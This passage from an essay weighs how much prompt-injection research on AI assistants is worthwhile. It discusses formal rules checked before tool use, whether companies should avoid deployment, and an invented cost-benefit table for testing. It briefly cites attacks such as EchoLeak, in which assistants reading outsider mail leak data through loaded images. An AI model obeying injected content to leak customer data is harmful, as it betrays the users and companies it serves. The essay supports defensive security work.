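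His count mainly covers older subjects, such as altered images and the privacy of training data, with little on office assistants. Zhang acknowledges that it also leaves out defences that companies build but never publish. He complains that defence gets too little reward, but he does not want fewer attack papers.

Nobody yet knows how to remove the root cause of prompt injection. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest working around it with formal rules that software checks before running a tool. A rule might forbid the database tool from deleting data, or limit a weather tool to 100 queries a second. Such rules could prevent whole classes of damage, and a company that can write them should do so before paying for another round of attacks.

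Testing is still necessary alongside this work because companies are using their products now and can't wait for a solution that may never come. Defenders also need people to attack a supposed solution to see whether it works, as *The Attacker Moves Second* showed.

The objection does hold against a research programme that only produces attacks. Once several teams have shown that assistants can leak data through images, a tool that automatically finds and fixes such leaks is worth more than another demonstration of the same one.

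### Should companies simply not deploy?

Sometimes companies shouldn't deploy an AI system, as David C of the NCSC accepts. If an AI sales assistant saves a few minutes a day but could expose every customer's contract, the company may be better off without it.

Companies need evidence to make that choice, and much of it comes from attacks on real products. A manager who has read about EchoLeak, for example, knows to ask whether the assistant searches mail from outsiders and whether its answers can load images. Knowing only that AI carries risks would not be enough to tell a harmless drafting tool from a dangerous one.

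Deciding against AI doesn't remove a company's exposure either. Vendors add assistants to software that companies already have, as Atlassian did when it turned Rovo on by default, so somebody has to check that turning them off works. Woźniak cites a report that in 2025 Microsoft 365 ignored a setting meant to stop chosen users from installing certain Copilot agents. An administrator who had changed that setting could have wrongly believed the agents were unavailable. A company's suppliers may also use AI on the data it sends them.

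The argument would fail if every company stopped using these systems, because its first premise would then be false, but there is no sign of that happening. A single company that avoids them protects some of its own data, but its customers will still encounter AI systems elsewhere.

### How much research is enough?

The four premises show that some research is needed, but not whether the right amount is ten times the current level or half of it. That depends on how often attacks occur, how much damage they do, and how much harm a test prevents.

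Suppose the sales assistant's vendor has 200 customers and a thorough test costs $50,000. Suppose also that each customer has a 1% chance per year of losing $500,000 through a flaw in the shared product, and that the test would lead to repairs that halve this chance.

| Yearly chance of an attack on each customer | Expected saving for one customer | Expected saving for all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,500 | $500,000 |
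| 0.1% | $250 | $50,000 |
| 0.01% | $25 | $5,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the same test can be worth buying in one case and not in another. At 1%, it saves ten times its cost in the first year. At 0.1% it breaks even, and at 0.01% the money would be better spent elsewhere. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for prompt injection against ordinary companies.

By the table's figures, testing would cost a single customer $50,000 and save it only $2,500, so it makes sense to test the shared product once for everyone. The vendor is in the best position to do this, but may do too little because its customers bear most of the losses. Independent researchers and public bodies can do some of the testing that the vendor doesn't. Each customer then has to test only its own settings and permissions.

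Views about AI's future do matter here. Someone who expects most companies to run powerful agents within two years should want more testers trained now than someone who expects companies to lose interest in them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend estimating how likely attackers are to use a technique, and how much harm it could do, before building an elaborate test for it. They accept that this will miss some threats that later become serious, but argue that researchers have limited time and must choose anyway.

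A sensible funder would favour research on widely used products that can take irreversible actions, and on attacks that a thief could afford. They would also set aside money for repeating old attacks after each fix. Researchers get less attention for this work than for a new discovery, but it shows customers whether they are still exposed.
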